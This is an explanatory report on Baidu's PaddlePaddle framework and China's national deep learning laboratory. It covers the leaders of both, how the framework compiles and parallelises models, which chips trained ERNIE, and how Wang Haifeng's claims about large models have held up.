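# The leaders of Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework and China's national deep learning laboratory

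## What are PaddlePaddle and the national deep learning laboratory, and who has led them?

PaddlePaddle (飞桨) is an open-source deep learning framework that programmers use to define, train and run neural networks. Baidu, the Beijing company that runs China's best-known search engine, wrote it for its own engineers, published the code in 2016 and trains its ERNIE (文心) family of large AI models on it. Since 2017 Baidu has also led a state-designated deep learning laboratory. Xu Wei led the development of the first version of PaddlePaddle, and Ma Yanjun has since run the platform and Baidu's dealings with the outside developers who build on it. The laboratory's first head was Lin Yuanqing, and its current director is Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer.

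### A framework built for a search engine

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. To train the network, a computer runs examples through it and measures the error, L, between the output and the desired answer. The computer then calculates how a small change in each parameter w would affect L, and adjusts w in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Training repeats this process many times.

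A programmer could write all of this by hand, but would have to work out new derivatives whenever the network changed and write new low-level code for each new chip. With a framework, the programmer describes the layers of the network in a few lines. The framework then computes the derivatives, assigns the arithmetic to the chips, splits the work across several machines when one is too slow, and prepares the trained model for use in a product. PyTorch, which was developed at Facebook, is the best-known example.

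Baidu's need for such a tool came from its products. *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, a NeurIPS conference abstract from Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, lists voice search, image search, online advertising and web search among the services that had used deep learning since July 2012. Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, announced the institute in 2013 and became its director. He later said in a speech, reported in Huanqiu's *李彦宏:百度牵头组建深度学习国家队 向女排学习* (2017), that he took the title because his name would attract specialists, not because he knew much about deep learning. Kai Yu ran the research. He led AI work at Baidu from April 2012 to June 2015, and IT World Canada credits him with founding the institute.

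A search engine's traffic yields more training data than one machine can process in a reasonable time. Baidu therefore designed PaddlePaddle around parallel training across many machines, according to a case study by Intel, a hardware partner with some interest in praising the result. The name stands for "PArallel Distributed Deep LEarning" (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

Baidu's engineers also had few existing frameworks to borrow from. According to an IT World Canada profile of Xu Wei, PaddlePaddle had been in development for more than three years, so work started around 2013. Google, Microsoft and Amazon released their own frameworks only in the two years before Baidu did, so in 2013 Baidu's engineers could use academic tools but not Google's TensorFlow.

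Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, announced the public release at the company's annual conference. Baidu (2016) promised to release the full code on the hosting site GitHub on 30 September, under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use and alter it. Ng argued that rival frameworks gave researchers great flexibility but were hard to use, and that PaddlePaddle would suit ordinary programmers. Xu compared designing a model in it to writing pseudocode, the informal shorthand programmers use to sketch an algorithm.

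Baidu did not mention independence from foreign software in that announcement, and one of the supporters it quoted was Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley and OpenAI. The connection with self-reliance, the Chinese government's aim of depending less on foreign technology, became prominent later. *Deep learning rising in importance within booming AI sector* (Fan, 2022) reported that by 2022 deep learning frameworks were among the technologies the state supported under its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

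Accounts of the early project name two technical leads with different roles. The 2016 announcement lists Xu as the leader of PaddlePaddle development, and he was then Baidu's only Distinguished Scientist. Yi Wang, who had worked at Google, Tencent and LinkedIn, was technical lead of Baidu's AI Platform team. His speaker biography from MLconf, a machine learning conference, describes that team as a primary contributor to PaddlePaddle. This means he led a group that wrote much of the code, but not necessarily the whole project.

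The name has since come to cover much more than the framework. Baidu's July 2020 brochure, *PaddlePaddle*, describes a platform with a core for training and running models, a library of more than 140 algorithms, and ready-made kits for tasks such as reading text in images or finding defects in castings. It lists ERNIE as a kit for language understanding. The platform also included a teaching site called AI Studio and two commercial products for companies that wanted to build models with little or no programming.

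### The national laboratory

In 2015, Robin Li proposed a project similar to the national laboratory while serving on a national political advisory body. His "China Brain" would be the world's largest deep learning computing platform, built with state backing. In February 2017, Baidu announced that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, had approved a National Engineering Laboratory for Deep Learning Technology and Application under Baidu's lead. Marbridge Consulting's *Baidu to Lead Construction of National Deep Learning Technology Lab* (2017) lists four partners: Tsinghua University, Beihang University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

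According to Synced's *Baidu leads China's Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory* (2017), the deep learning laboratory was one of 19 national engineering laboratories that the NDRC approved in one round, and Baidu had a part in two of the others, on big data software and on brain-like AI.

The laboratory opened on Baidu's campus on 2 March 2017. Its remit had seven areas:

- deep learning itself
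- computer vision
- computer hearing
- biometric identification
- new forms of interaction between people and machines
- standardisation services
- intellectual property in deep learning

Xinhua's *Baidu sets up deep learning lab* (2017), drawing on Baidu's press release, reported that the laboratory's declared goal was to pool the resources of government, industry and universities. At the opening, Sun Wei, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for high-technology industry, said the ministry's reason for the laboratory was that China had no shared platform for deep learning, so its developers kept repeating work already done. Li told the audience that the laboratory was the "national team" of deep learning and should model itself on the successful women's volleyball team, not the men's football team. Synced's *China's National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology was Established*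 (2017) also reported this remark.

Lin Yuanqing headed the laboratory at first. He directed Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning and had earlier run a research group at NEC's American laboratory, where his team won the first ImageNet image recognition contest. He shared the direction of the national laboratory with Xu Wei and two academicians, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua and Li Wei of Beihang.

Andrew Ng later questioned Lin about the plans in an undated video, *Yuanqing Lin interview*. Lin described a single platform that would offer researchers PaddlePaddle, large computing resources, large datasets and a way to get successful work into Baidu's products. He said other researchers could also repeat a paper's result with one command if its code, data and computing set-up were all on the platform. Baidu's AI Studio, with its open data and free processor time, came to resemble this platform, but the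 2020 brochure describes it only as a Baidu service.

Lin took over Baidu Research, the company's research arm, from Ng in March 2017 and lost that post in a reshuffle at the end of August. Dou (2017) reported in *Head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning Lin Yuanqing Confirms Departure* that he resigned in October to start a company. Wang Haifeng succeeded him at Baidu Research and probably took over the national laboratory at about the same time or soon after, but Baidu's biography of him, *Haifeng Wang*, gives no date for the directorship.

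That biography already calls the laboratory by its present name, the National Engineering Research Center of Deep Learning Technology and Application. The name changed as part of a general reorganisation of state research bodies, not for any reason specific to Baidu. In August 2017 three ministries issued the *国家科技创新基地优化整合方案* (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2017), a plan to consolidate national research bases because they overlapped and their purposes were unclear. NDRC's new rules for engineering research centres, the *国家工程研究中心管理办法*, took effect on 1 September 2020. They repealed the separate rules for National Engineering Laboratories and prescribed one name for all the centres they governed. It is uncertain when Baidu's laboratory changed its name. A comparable body, the National Engineering Research Center for Educational Big Data, also won NDRC approval in 2017 and joined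 the new list in 2021, so 2021 is a reasonable guess for Baidu's.

The laboratory's funding and output are much harder to establish. When Ng asked Lin how much the government was putting in, Lin answered that it would invest "some funding" in infrastructure, but that the laboratory's standing as a flagship for national projects and policy mattered more. This is consistent with the 2020 rules, which ran until September 2025 and made the host organisation responsible for finding the money to build and run a centre. The state could add investment grants, a subsidy after a good evaluation, and tax relief on imported research equipment. Baidu therefore probably bears most of the cost, though there is no figure in either Lin's answer or the rules.

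The state itself receives detailed information about the centres. Under the rules, the NDRC evaluated every centre once every three years on a five-step scale, and withdrew the title from any that failed once or barely passed twice in a row. The NDRC's companion guide, *国家工程研究中心评价工作指南*, required each centre to report its research spending, staff numbers, patents, income from technology, and money received for state-commissioned work, with outside auditors certifying the financial entries. Each centre also had to describe its contribution to breaking "chokepoints" (卡脖子), core technologies whose absence holds an industry back.

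However, the results went to the supervising departments, and neither document required anyone to publish them. Outsiders also cannot easily separate the laboratory's research from Baidu's. A centre without its own legal identity could count only the work of staff formally assigned to it, but outsiders have no staff list and must rely on the affiliations that authors choose to print on their papers.

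### Wang Haifeng

Before taking this position, Wang researched language, above all machine translation. He earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at the Harbin Institute of Technology. An old curriculum vitae on the university's site, *王海峰* (2024), lists a period at Microsoft's research laboratory in China, then a year and a half at the internet company iSilk.com. From March 2002 to January 2010 he worked at Toshiba's research centre in China, where he rose to chief research scientist and deputy director.

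He joined Baidu in January 2010. He built up departments there for natural language processing, internet data, image search and speech, according to a profile in Huanqiu's *百度副总裁王海峰*. The search engine gave him an enormous and growing supply of text, which a translation researcher at an electronics company would have lacked. Baidu made him a vice president in 2013, and he ran its core search products from 2014 to 2017.

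His academic standing rose over the same years. Liao (2019) noted in *Baidu Names AI Chief Wang Haifeng as New CTO* that Wang was the first Chinese president in the fifty-year history of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society for research on language and computing. *Haifeng Wang*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, dates his presidency to 2013. The ACL elected him a fellow in 2016, and he was the founding chair of its Asia-Pacific chapter.

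Much of Wang's later rise followed the departures of more famous colleagues. When Ng left in March 2017, Wang became head of Baidu's AI group, reporting to the chief operating officer, Lu Qi. That August he also took over Baidu Research (TechNode, *Baidu's VP Wang Haifeng now leads Baidu Research Institute*, 2017). In May 2018 Baidu announced that Lu would also leave, and on the same day promoted Wang to senior vice president and general manager of the AI group (Synced, *Baidu COO Qi Lu Out*, 2018).

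Wang became chief technology officer in May 2019. The post had been empty for nine years, since an exodus of managers, and he kept his responsibility for the AI and technology groups, according to Ye and Teng (2019) in *Baidu Names New Tech Chief After Nine Years Without CTO*. He therefore oversaw the research, the framework and, for a time, the business of selling both. In May 2022, Robin Li handed that business, the AI Cloud Group, to Shen Dou, an executive vice president who had been running Baidu's mobile products, as described in TechNode's *Baidu adjusts leadership to prioritize AI and cloud business* (2022).

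### Ma Yanjun, Yu Dianhai and Wu Tian

Ma Yanjun shares Wang's background in machine translation. His biography on The Org, *Ma Yanjun*, lists more than 20 research publications and a seat on the editorial board of the journal *Machine Translation*. At Baidu he founded the Xiaodu robot project, which showcased several of the company's AI technologies, and led the work that enabled Baidu's news feed to analyse the content of articles. He then became director of the deep learning platform, responsible for PaddlePaddle.

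The biography, which is undated, also places him on the board of the LF AI & Data Foundation, the branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source projects in AI and data. By 2020, Baidu and the Linux Foundation were jointly certifying deep learning engineers in China.

By April 2022, the last date for which his post is confirmed here, Ma was general manager of Baidu's AI technology ecosystem, meaning the chip makers, software developers and client companies whose products work with PaddlePaddle. He told Fan that the ecosystem needed a manager because a framework, like an operating system, sits between chips and applications and is of little use without both. He also said that China was short of people who could work on the underlying technology, and that a company needed at least three to six months to bring an AI application into use. Both obstacles lay outside the code, which suggests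 how far his job had moved from engineering towards training and persuasion.

Two other people have also led PaddlePaddle, though there is less public information about them. Yu Dianhai was the platform's chief architect, responsible for the design of the core framework. It is unconfirmed whether Yu still holds that post. Wu Tian, a Baidu vice president, oversaw PaddlePaddle and was also deputy director of the national laboratory under Wang.

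## How does PaddlePaddle work, and how far does it free Chinese AI from foreign software and chips?

PaddlePaddle does much the same job as PyTorch and now works in a similar way. It gives Baidu control over the software that trains ERNIE, but it has not freed the company from Nvidia, the American chip designer. Nvidia chips trained most of the ERNIE models whose hardware is known. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, which make other leading Chinese models, rely on different frameworks.

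### From Python code to chip instructions

A framework treats a neural network as a graph. The graph's nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication, and the data flowing between them are tensors, which are arrays of numbers. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from this representation. It is the fullest account of the platform's design from its own leaders, and Yu Dianhai, Ma Yanjun, Wu Tian and Wang Haifeng are among its authors.

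With a dynamic graph, the framework runs each operator as soon as Python reaches that line. The programmer can print intermediate results and use ordinary loops and conditions, so mistakes are easy to find, but the framework handles only one operator at a time and so cannot rearrange the work. With a static graph, the framework assembles and compiles the whole calculation before running any of it. The program usually runs faster, but the code is harder to write and debug.

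The difference is visible in RMSNorm, a small step that many language models repeat in every layer. It rescales a list of numbers x by their typical size: y = w · x / √(mean(x²) + ε), where w is a learned weight and ε is a tiny constant. When the code runs line by line, the chip squares the numbers, writes the squares to memory, reads them back to take the mean, and handles the remaining steps the same way. A compiler can fuse these steps into one chip program, called a kernel, and avoid most of the trips to memory. On an Nvidia A100, according to the technology site BestHub, PaddlePaddle's fused version ran about four times as fast as the line-by-line version and 14% faster than a version fused by hand.

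Whole models gain much less, because they spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications that already run efficiently. According to PaddlePaddle's *2.5.0 Release Note*, work on an earlier version of the compiler sped up the image model ResNet50 by 12% and the language model BERT by 10%.

PaddlePaddle lets programmers write dynamic code and then compiles it for them. PaddlePaddle's *Paddle 3.0 编译器全链路*, a guide to the compiler, sets out three stages:

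1. A translator called SOT intercepts the program's bytecode, the simplified instructions that Python runs, and records the operators as a graph.
2. PaddlePaddle rewrites the graph in its own intermediate language, PIR, in which each value has exactly one definition. This makes it easier to work out the size of every tensor and simplify the calculation.
3. The compiler, CINN, fuses groups of operators and generates kernels for the chip.

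If the conversion fails, PaddlePaddle can go back to running the code line by line. PyTorch has had a compiler that intercepts Python at the same point since version 2.0 in 2023, so this part of the design is not unique to PaddlePaddle.

Static graphs are also useful after training because they let a company put a model into a product without the Python code that created it. Baidu's PaddleOCR, a kit for reading text in images, converts its trained models to static graphs for this reason, according to the *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025).

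Baidu released version 3.0 of the framework on 1 April 2025. Baidu Tech Salon's *PaddlePaddle Framework 3.0 Released* lists the new compiler and PIR among its five main features, along with automatic parallelism, support for more kinds of chip, and higher-order derivatives for scientific computing. Most code written for 2.x runs on 3.0 unchanged, according to PaddlePaddle's *3.0 Beta Release Note*.

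### Splitting a model across many chips

Large models do not fit on one chip. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) puts the memory needed for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 2.1 terabytes, counting only the parameters and the extra values that the training method keeps for each one. Nvidia's V100, a common training chip at the time, held at most 32 gigabytes, so engineers would need at least 66 of them before loading any text. They can divide the work in several ways:

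- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The groups then average their results before changing the parameters.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication. They have to exchange partial results within every layer, which requires very fast links.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next chip, as on an assembly line.
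- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and send each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, and tokens travel to whichever chips hold the experts they need.

A pipeline leaves some chips idle while the first batch moves through the stages and again while the last batch finishes. With p stages of equal length and m small batches, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 12 stages and 48 batches, that is 11/59, or about 19%. Engineers reduce the idle time by giving each chip several short sections of the model instead of one long one.

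Baidu combined all of these methods for ERNIE 5.0, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Caixin Global (2025). The model uses fewer than 3% of them for any one token. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists the final setup as 4-way tensor, 12-way pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism, plus a form of data parallelism that divides the extra values kept by the training method among the chips instead of copying them to each one.

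The most serious problem was that, early in training, the model sometimes sent too many tokens to the same few experts, and the chips holding those experts ran out of memory. Baidu's engineers kept all the tokens rather than discard the surplus, to protect the model's quality. To save memory, they stored intermediate results as 8-bit numbers and extended PaddlePaddle's memory manager so that it moved data off a chip only when the chip was about to run out. They also ran the components that turn images and sound into tokens on separate machines from the main model. A component called FlashMask, which handles the different ways text and images need to be read, made training as a whole more than 20% faster.

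Choosing such an arrangement by hand requires expertise in both the model and the hardware, so Ao and colleagues wanted the framework to choose it. A programmer attaches a short label to each tensor, which specifies how to split it across processes. For example, a table of 6 rows and 8 columns labelled [0, −1] is split by rows across a line of two processes, so each process gets 3 rows and all 8 columns. If the next operator needs a different split, the framework inserts the necessary communication. A separate description of the cluster records each chip's speed, memory and connections. A cost model estimates how long a given split would take on that cluster, and a planner searches for a better one.

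The paper reports that the system trained a 146-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s at 48.65% of their theoretical peak speed. In Baidu's operations, the system's fault handling cut the number of failed long training jobs by 34.49%.

Version 3.0 made these ideas simpler to use. According to BestHub's *How PaddlePaddle 3.0 Simplifies Large‑Model Distributed Training with Automatic Parallelism*, the programmer labels a few tensors with a command called shard_tensor, and the framework works out the rest. Baidu's engineers still designed a strategy specifically for ERNIE 5.0, so automatic parallelism is probably most valuable to companies without engineers who can do the same.

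### How much of the chips' speed reaches the model

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the computation the model itself needs. FLOPs are floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the measure as:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) / peak FLOPs per second

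Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the output, and about four calculate the derivatives. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token activates count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an unrelated model, uses this convention and leaves out any arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory.

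Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 technical report of 2025 gives an MFU of about 47% for its largest language model, trained on Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs). That model has 300 billion parameters and activates 47 billion per token, as the name Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT* indicates. *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 at 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The H800, which Nvidia made for China, has slower links between chips but the same peak. Rearranging the formula gives the speed of one GPU:

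tokens per second = 0.47 × 989.5 × 10¹² / (6 × 47 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,650

At that rate, 2,000 GPUs would process about 3.3 million tokens per second, or 285 billion a day. If every token activated all 300 billion parameters, each GPU would process only about 260 tokens per second. The true figure for ERNIE 4.5 is slightly below 1,650, because the 6-FLOP rule omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. If Baidu measured MFU against the chips' peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which ERNIE 4.5 also used, the true figure would be about twice as high.

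*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for an MFU of more than 40%, so 47% is good. But MFU measures how well engineers use their chips, not how fast the chips are. The Beam model reached only 21% on Nvidia's newer B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so each chip did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, almost the same as the 465 trillion in the ERNIE example. High utilisation is especially valuable to a company that cannot freely buy the fastest chips.

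### The operating-system argument

Wang Haifeng and Ma Yanjun both compare a deep learning framework to an operating system. If Chinese developers all learn a foreign framework, Chinese chip makers have to adapt their chips to software whose maintainers have more reason to prioritize Nvidia. With a domestic framework, Baidu can build in support for Chinese chips from the start, and a foreign government cannot cut off updates to the framework.

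The comparison overstates the danger of losing access. PyTorch is open source, so Chinese companies can keep and alter their copies whatever happens. Moving between frameworks is easier than moving between operating systems, because a trained model is mostly a file of numbers that engineers can convert. Baidu publishes ERNIE 4.5 in both PaddlePaddle and PyTorch formats. Chip makers can also adapt PyTorch themselves, as Huawei has done for its Ascend AI chips.

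The argument is stronger when it comes to making Chinese chips usable. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the chips' software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for training for at least the next few years. A framework that supports domestic chips well would hide some of these problems from the people who build models.

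PaddlePaddle provides this support by keeping a model's code separate from the kernels that run it. When the code calls for an operator, the framework looks up the kernel for the chip in use. A new chip therefore needs its own kernels, potentially hundreds. Version 2.5 introduced more than 150 basic operators, and PaddlePaddle can break down many of the more complicated operators into these, so a chip maker has fewer kernels to write.

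*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* reports that Huawei's Ascend 910 was worse than a GPU at handling tensors of changing size but strong at 16-bit arithmetic. Baidu's engineers had to customise layers and rebalance the pipeline to suit it.

ERNIE 4.5 is a more recent test, because Baidu has published instructions for fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) on three kinds of chip, including Kunlun, from Baidu's own chip unit, Kunlunxin. The table gives the minimum number of cards needed to adjust all the parameters of the 300-billion-parameter model. The figures come from Baidu's *ERNIEKit* documentation and its guides for Kunlun (*Kunlunxin XPU ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-Base* quick start) and Ascend (*Ascend NPU* quick start).

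| Chip | Memory per card | Minimum number of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A- or H-series GPU | 80 GB | 96 |
| Kunlun P800 | 96 GB | 112 |
| Huawei Ascend | 64 GB | 128 (160 recommended) |

PaddlePaddle works on all three. The Kunlun set-up needs 40% more memory in total than the Nvidia one, though the settings may differ in other ways. The gap is much larger with Baidu's newest method, which uses 8-bit numbers and moves some data to ordinary memory. This method cuts the requirement from 96 GPUs to 16, but Baidu lists it only for Nvidia's H-series.

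### Which chips trained ERNIE?

| Model | Training chips |
|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 |
| ERNIE Bot (2023) | Nvidia GPUs |
| ERNIE 4.5 (2025) | Nvidia GPUs |
| ERNIE 5.0 (2026) | Probably Nvidia GPUs |
| ERNIE 5.1 (2026) | Kunlun P800 for at least part of one version |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (2026) | Unconfirmed |

Baidu began using Chinese chips for large models early on. Ao and colleagues trained the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE on up to 1,920 neural processors, and each processor kept 91.7% of its speed as the cluster and its workload grew. But Baidu then used Nvidia GPUs for ERNIE Bot, its first public chatbot. Baidu Tech Salon's *Inside Baidu's High‑Performance GPU Cluster* describes the GPU cluster, which Baidu planned with Nvidia from June 2021 and finished in April 2022, with room for more than ten thousand GPUs. PaddlePaddle already ran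 on Ascend by then, so a lack of framework support does not explain the choice.

The ERNIE 5.0 entry is inferred from the report's account of the training system, which names no chip model but refers to GPUs throughout and describes a memory tool that relies on CUDA.

The best evidence of a change is a May 2026 announcement by Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business. He said that a cluster made up entirely of domestic Kunlun chips had trained an "important version" of ERNIE 5.1 with an effective training rate of 97%, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet's report. An effective training rate normally means the share of time a cluster spends training instead of recovering from faults. The figure is therefore evidence that the chips were reliable, but it doesn't measure their speed and can't be compared with an MFU of 47%.

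The statement also covers less than it seems to. According to The Decoder, Baidu made ERNIE 5.1 by extracting a smaller model from ERNIE 5.0, which avoided most of the cost of training from scratch. Much of what ERNIE 5.1 learned therefore came from ERNIE 5.0's training, which probably used Nvidia chips.

Kunlun chips have enough computing power for a full training run. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) rates the P800 at 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a third of an H100. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which Baidu released in November 2026, activates 14 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33.5 trillion tokens, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about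 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand P800s running at 30% of their peak speed could do this in about a month, and Shen said that Kunlunxin had delivered several clusters of that size since 2025.

Baidu has moved much further away from Nvidia in inference, which means running finished models. By November 2025 the P800 was handling the vast majority of the company's inference, according to Shen in Yicai Global's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*. Its successor, the M100 inference chip, went on sale in 2026. That September it joined an official catalogue of secure and reliable AI chips, which helps Baidu sell it to state bodies that must buy domestic technology. Baidu plans to launch the M300, for both training and inference, in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026).

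Even these chips depend partly on foreign technology. Caixin Global reported in November 2025 that Baidu was relying on flexible overseas production for Kunlun and keeping the chips compatible with Nvidia's software. That compatibility makes it easier for customers to switch to Kunlun, but it also means Baidu has to keep following the standard set by Nvidia's software.

### Who uses PaddlePaddle?

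Baidu's own figures show very fast growth:

| Date | Developers | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.94 million | PaddlePaddle |
| May 2021 | 3.2 million | PaddlePaddle |
| November 2024 | 18.08 million | PaddlePaddle and ERNIE |
| September 2025 | 23.33 million | PaddlePaddle and ERNIE |

The more than fivefold rise between 2021 and 2024 reflects more than growth in the framework's users. ERNIE Bot appeared during that period, and the later totals can include people who build on ERNIE without writing PaddlePaddle code.

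The project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub lists the 2025 developer total alongside 760,000 companies and 1.1 million models (PaddlePaddle, version 3.2). That is one model for every 21 developers, so most of them have probably taken a course or tried the tools without producing a model that Baidu counts. For version 3.1, the totals were 21.85 million developers, 670,000 companies and the same 1.1 million models. Either the developers who joined between the two versions created very few models, or Baidu updates the model count less often.

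GitHub data can be used as a rough check from outside Baidu. In June 2024 the main PaddlePaddle repository had about 5,500 forks, which are personal copies that people usually make in order to change the code. Most users of a framework never need a fork, so the count is a poor measure of total users, but it suggests that thousands of people, rather than millions, work on the framework itself.

Several other Chinese AI companies have chosen software other than PaddlePaddle. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with its own system, HAI-LLM, and published code for running the model in PyTorch. Alibaba also distributes its Qwen models for use with PyTorch. Huawei, which has especially strong reasons to avoid American technology, develops its own framework, MindSpore. Like PaddlePaddle, MindSpore offers both dynamic and static graphs, fuses operators, and overlaps communication with computation when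 training large models. China's effort at self-reliance has therefore produced at least two domestic frameworks that compete for the same developers and chip makers, while PyTorch remains the framework that companies have in common.

Baidu also used a rival's software to train ERNIE 5.0. Its engineers moved tokens between the model's experts with DeepEP, an open-source communication library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia GPUs.

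## What have Wang Haifeng and Ma Yanjun said about large models, and how has it held up?

Wang Haifeng has been right about several directions large models would take, such as using search engines, acting as agents and writing code. His claims about Baidu's lead have held up less well. ERNIE 5.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on a prominent leaderboard in January 2026, but by September a rival's model had taken that place. Ma Yanjun has few known remarks on large models, and they mostly concern the framework used to build them.

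### Knowledge-enhanced models

Baidu presented ERNIE Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Wang had led ERNIE Bot's development, according to Yiou's *李彦宏坐镇,年轻人冲锋,老将离场* (2026). At the launch he called it the culmination of years of research and industry practice. Baidu (2023) listed six training techniques, three of which were already common elsewhere: imitating good sample answers, learning from people's ratings of answers, and learning from prompts. Baidu treated the other three as its special strengths. These were knowledge enhancement, retrieval augmentation, and dialogue augmentation, which helps a chatbot keep track of a conversation.

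Baidu used knowledge enhancement before ERNIE Bot. In *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), Yu Sun, Shuohuan Wang and colleagues, including Wang Haifeng, criticized models such as GPT-3 for learning from plain text alone, with no separate source of knowledge about language or the world. Baidu added a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as (Beijing, capital of, China). During training, engineers pair a fact from the graph with a sentence that expresses it and hide part of one or the other. The model learns to connect the wording with the fact by filling the gap. ERNIE 3.0 learned from ordinary text and the graph at the same time, according to DataFunTalk's *Baidu ERNIE 3.0*. By the time of ERNIE Bot, Baidu said the graph held 550 billion facts, according to Gasgoo's *Baidu officially unveils ERNIE Bot AI chatbot*.

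Facts that a model learned in training go out of date, and the model may reproduce them wrongly. Retrieval addresses this by finding passages d relevant to the question q and adding them to the prompt before the model answers, so the model draws its answer a from P(a | q, d) instead of P(a | q). Baidu refined this in ERNIE 3.5. According to The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5*, the system split a query into smaller pieces, looked them up in the knowledge graph and in search engines, and wrote the results into further prompts. For example, a question about a director's age when a film came out requires the director's date of birth and the film's release date.

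In May 2023, Wang demonstrated retrieval at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing. He asked ERNIE Bot which scientific achievements the organisers had announced at that year's opening ceremony, and it listed ten, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Highlights Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*. The event was too recent for the model to have learned about it in training, so this was a fair demonstration of what retrieval adds.

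Retrieval has since become a standard part of chatbots. Microsoft's Bing Chat already combined a language model with web search before ERNIE Bot appeared, but ERNIE still does best against foreign rivals in search. In May 2026, ERNIE 5.1 came fourth in the world on Search Arena, which ranks models that answer using a search engine, according to Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1* (2026).

The value of the knowledge graph is harder to judge, because outsiders would need to compare ERNIE Bot with a version trained without the graph. Baidu's emphasis has also shifted. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* presents a model that learns text, images, video and audio from scratch through a single task, predicting the next group of tokens.

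### The race with ChatGPT

Investors did not share Wang's confidence at the launch. Baidu lost about $3 billion in market value that day (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*). According to one programming blog post, Python Programming Learning Circle's *Baidu's ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) Launch*, Wang admitted that the model was not yet fully trained.

In an interview on the state television channel CCTV-10, apparently from the second half of 2023, Wang compared ERNIE Bot to Liu Changchun, who competed alone for China at the 1932 Olympics. China won its first gold medal 52 years later, in 1984, and Wang wanted Baidu to make the same progress in 52 weeks, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights into Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*. Baidu has taken much longer. ERNIE 5.0 was still eighth in the world on the LMArena text leaderboard in January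 2026, nearly three years after ERNIE Bot's launch.

On 21 September 2023, Wang spoke at a conference at Tsinghua University. Huanqiu's account of the speech, *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* (2023), claims that ERNIE Bot had surpassed ChatGPT overall and was far ahead of other Chinese models. The evidence was public tests, including ones by People's Data and Xinhuanet, which belong to Chinese state media, and a report by the market research firm IDC that gave ERNIE full marks on 7 of 12 measures. ChatGPT then ran on either GPT-3.5 or the much stronger GPT-4, and the claim did not distinguish between them.

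A more useful technical finding in the same speech was that, with the same amount of data and number of parameters, a model trained only on Chinese was better at generating text than a multilingual one, but worse at understanding and logic. This gave a Chinese company a reason to train on foreign-language text even if most of its customers wrote in Chinese.

### Do large models lead to general AI?

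At Baidu's Wave Summit developer conference in August 2023, Wang named understanding, generation, reasoning and memory as four core abilities. He argued that AI would come closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, as these abilities grew stronger. Large language models had all four, he said, and so brought the "dawn" (曙光) of general AI. He used the word again at Tsinghua that September and at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 9 November.

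He argued that more complicated skills depend on these four in different proportions. To solve a maths problem, for example, a model has to understand the question, remember the relevant facts, reason to a solution and write out the answer. Progress on the four should therefore bring progress on many tasks at once. Wang told Liu and Li (2023) in Wuzhen that ERNIE 4.0's logic had improved nearly three times as much as its understanding, and its memory more than twice as much (*百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化*).

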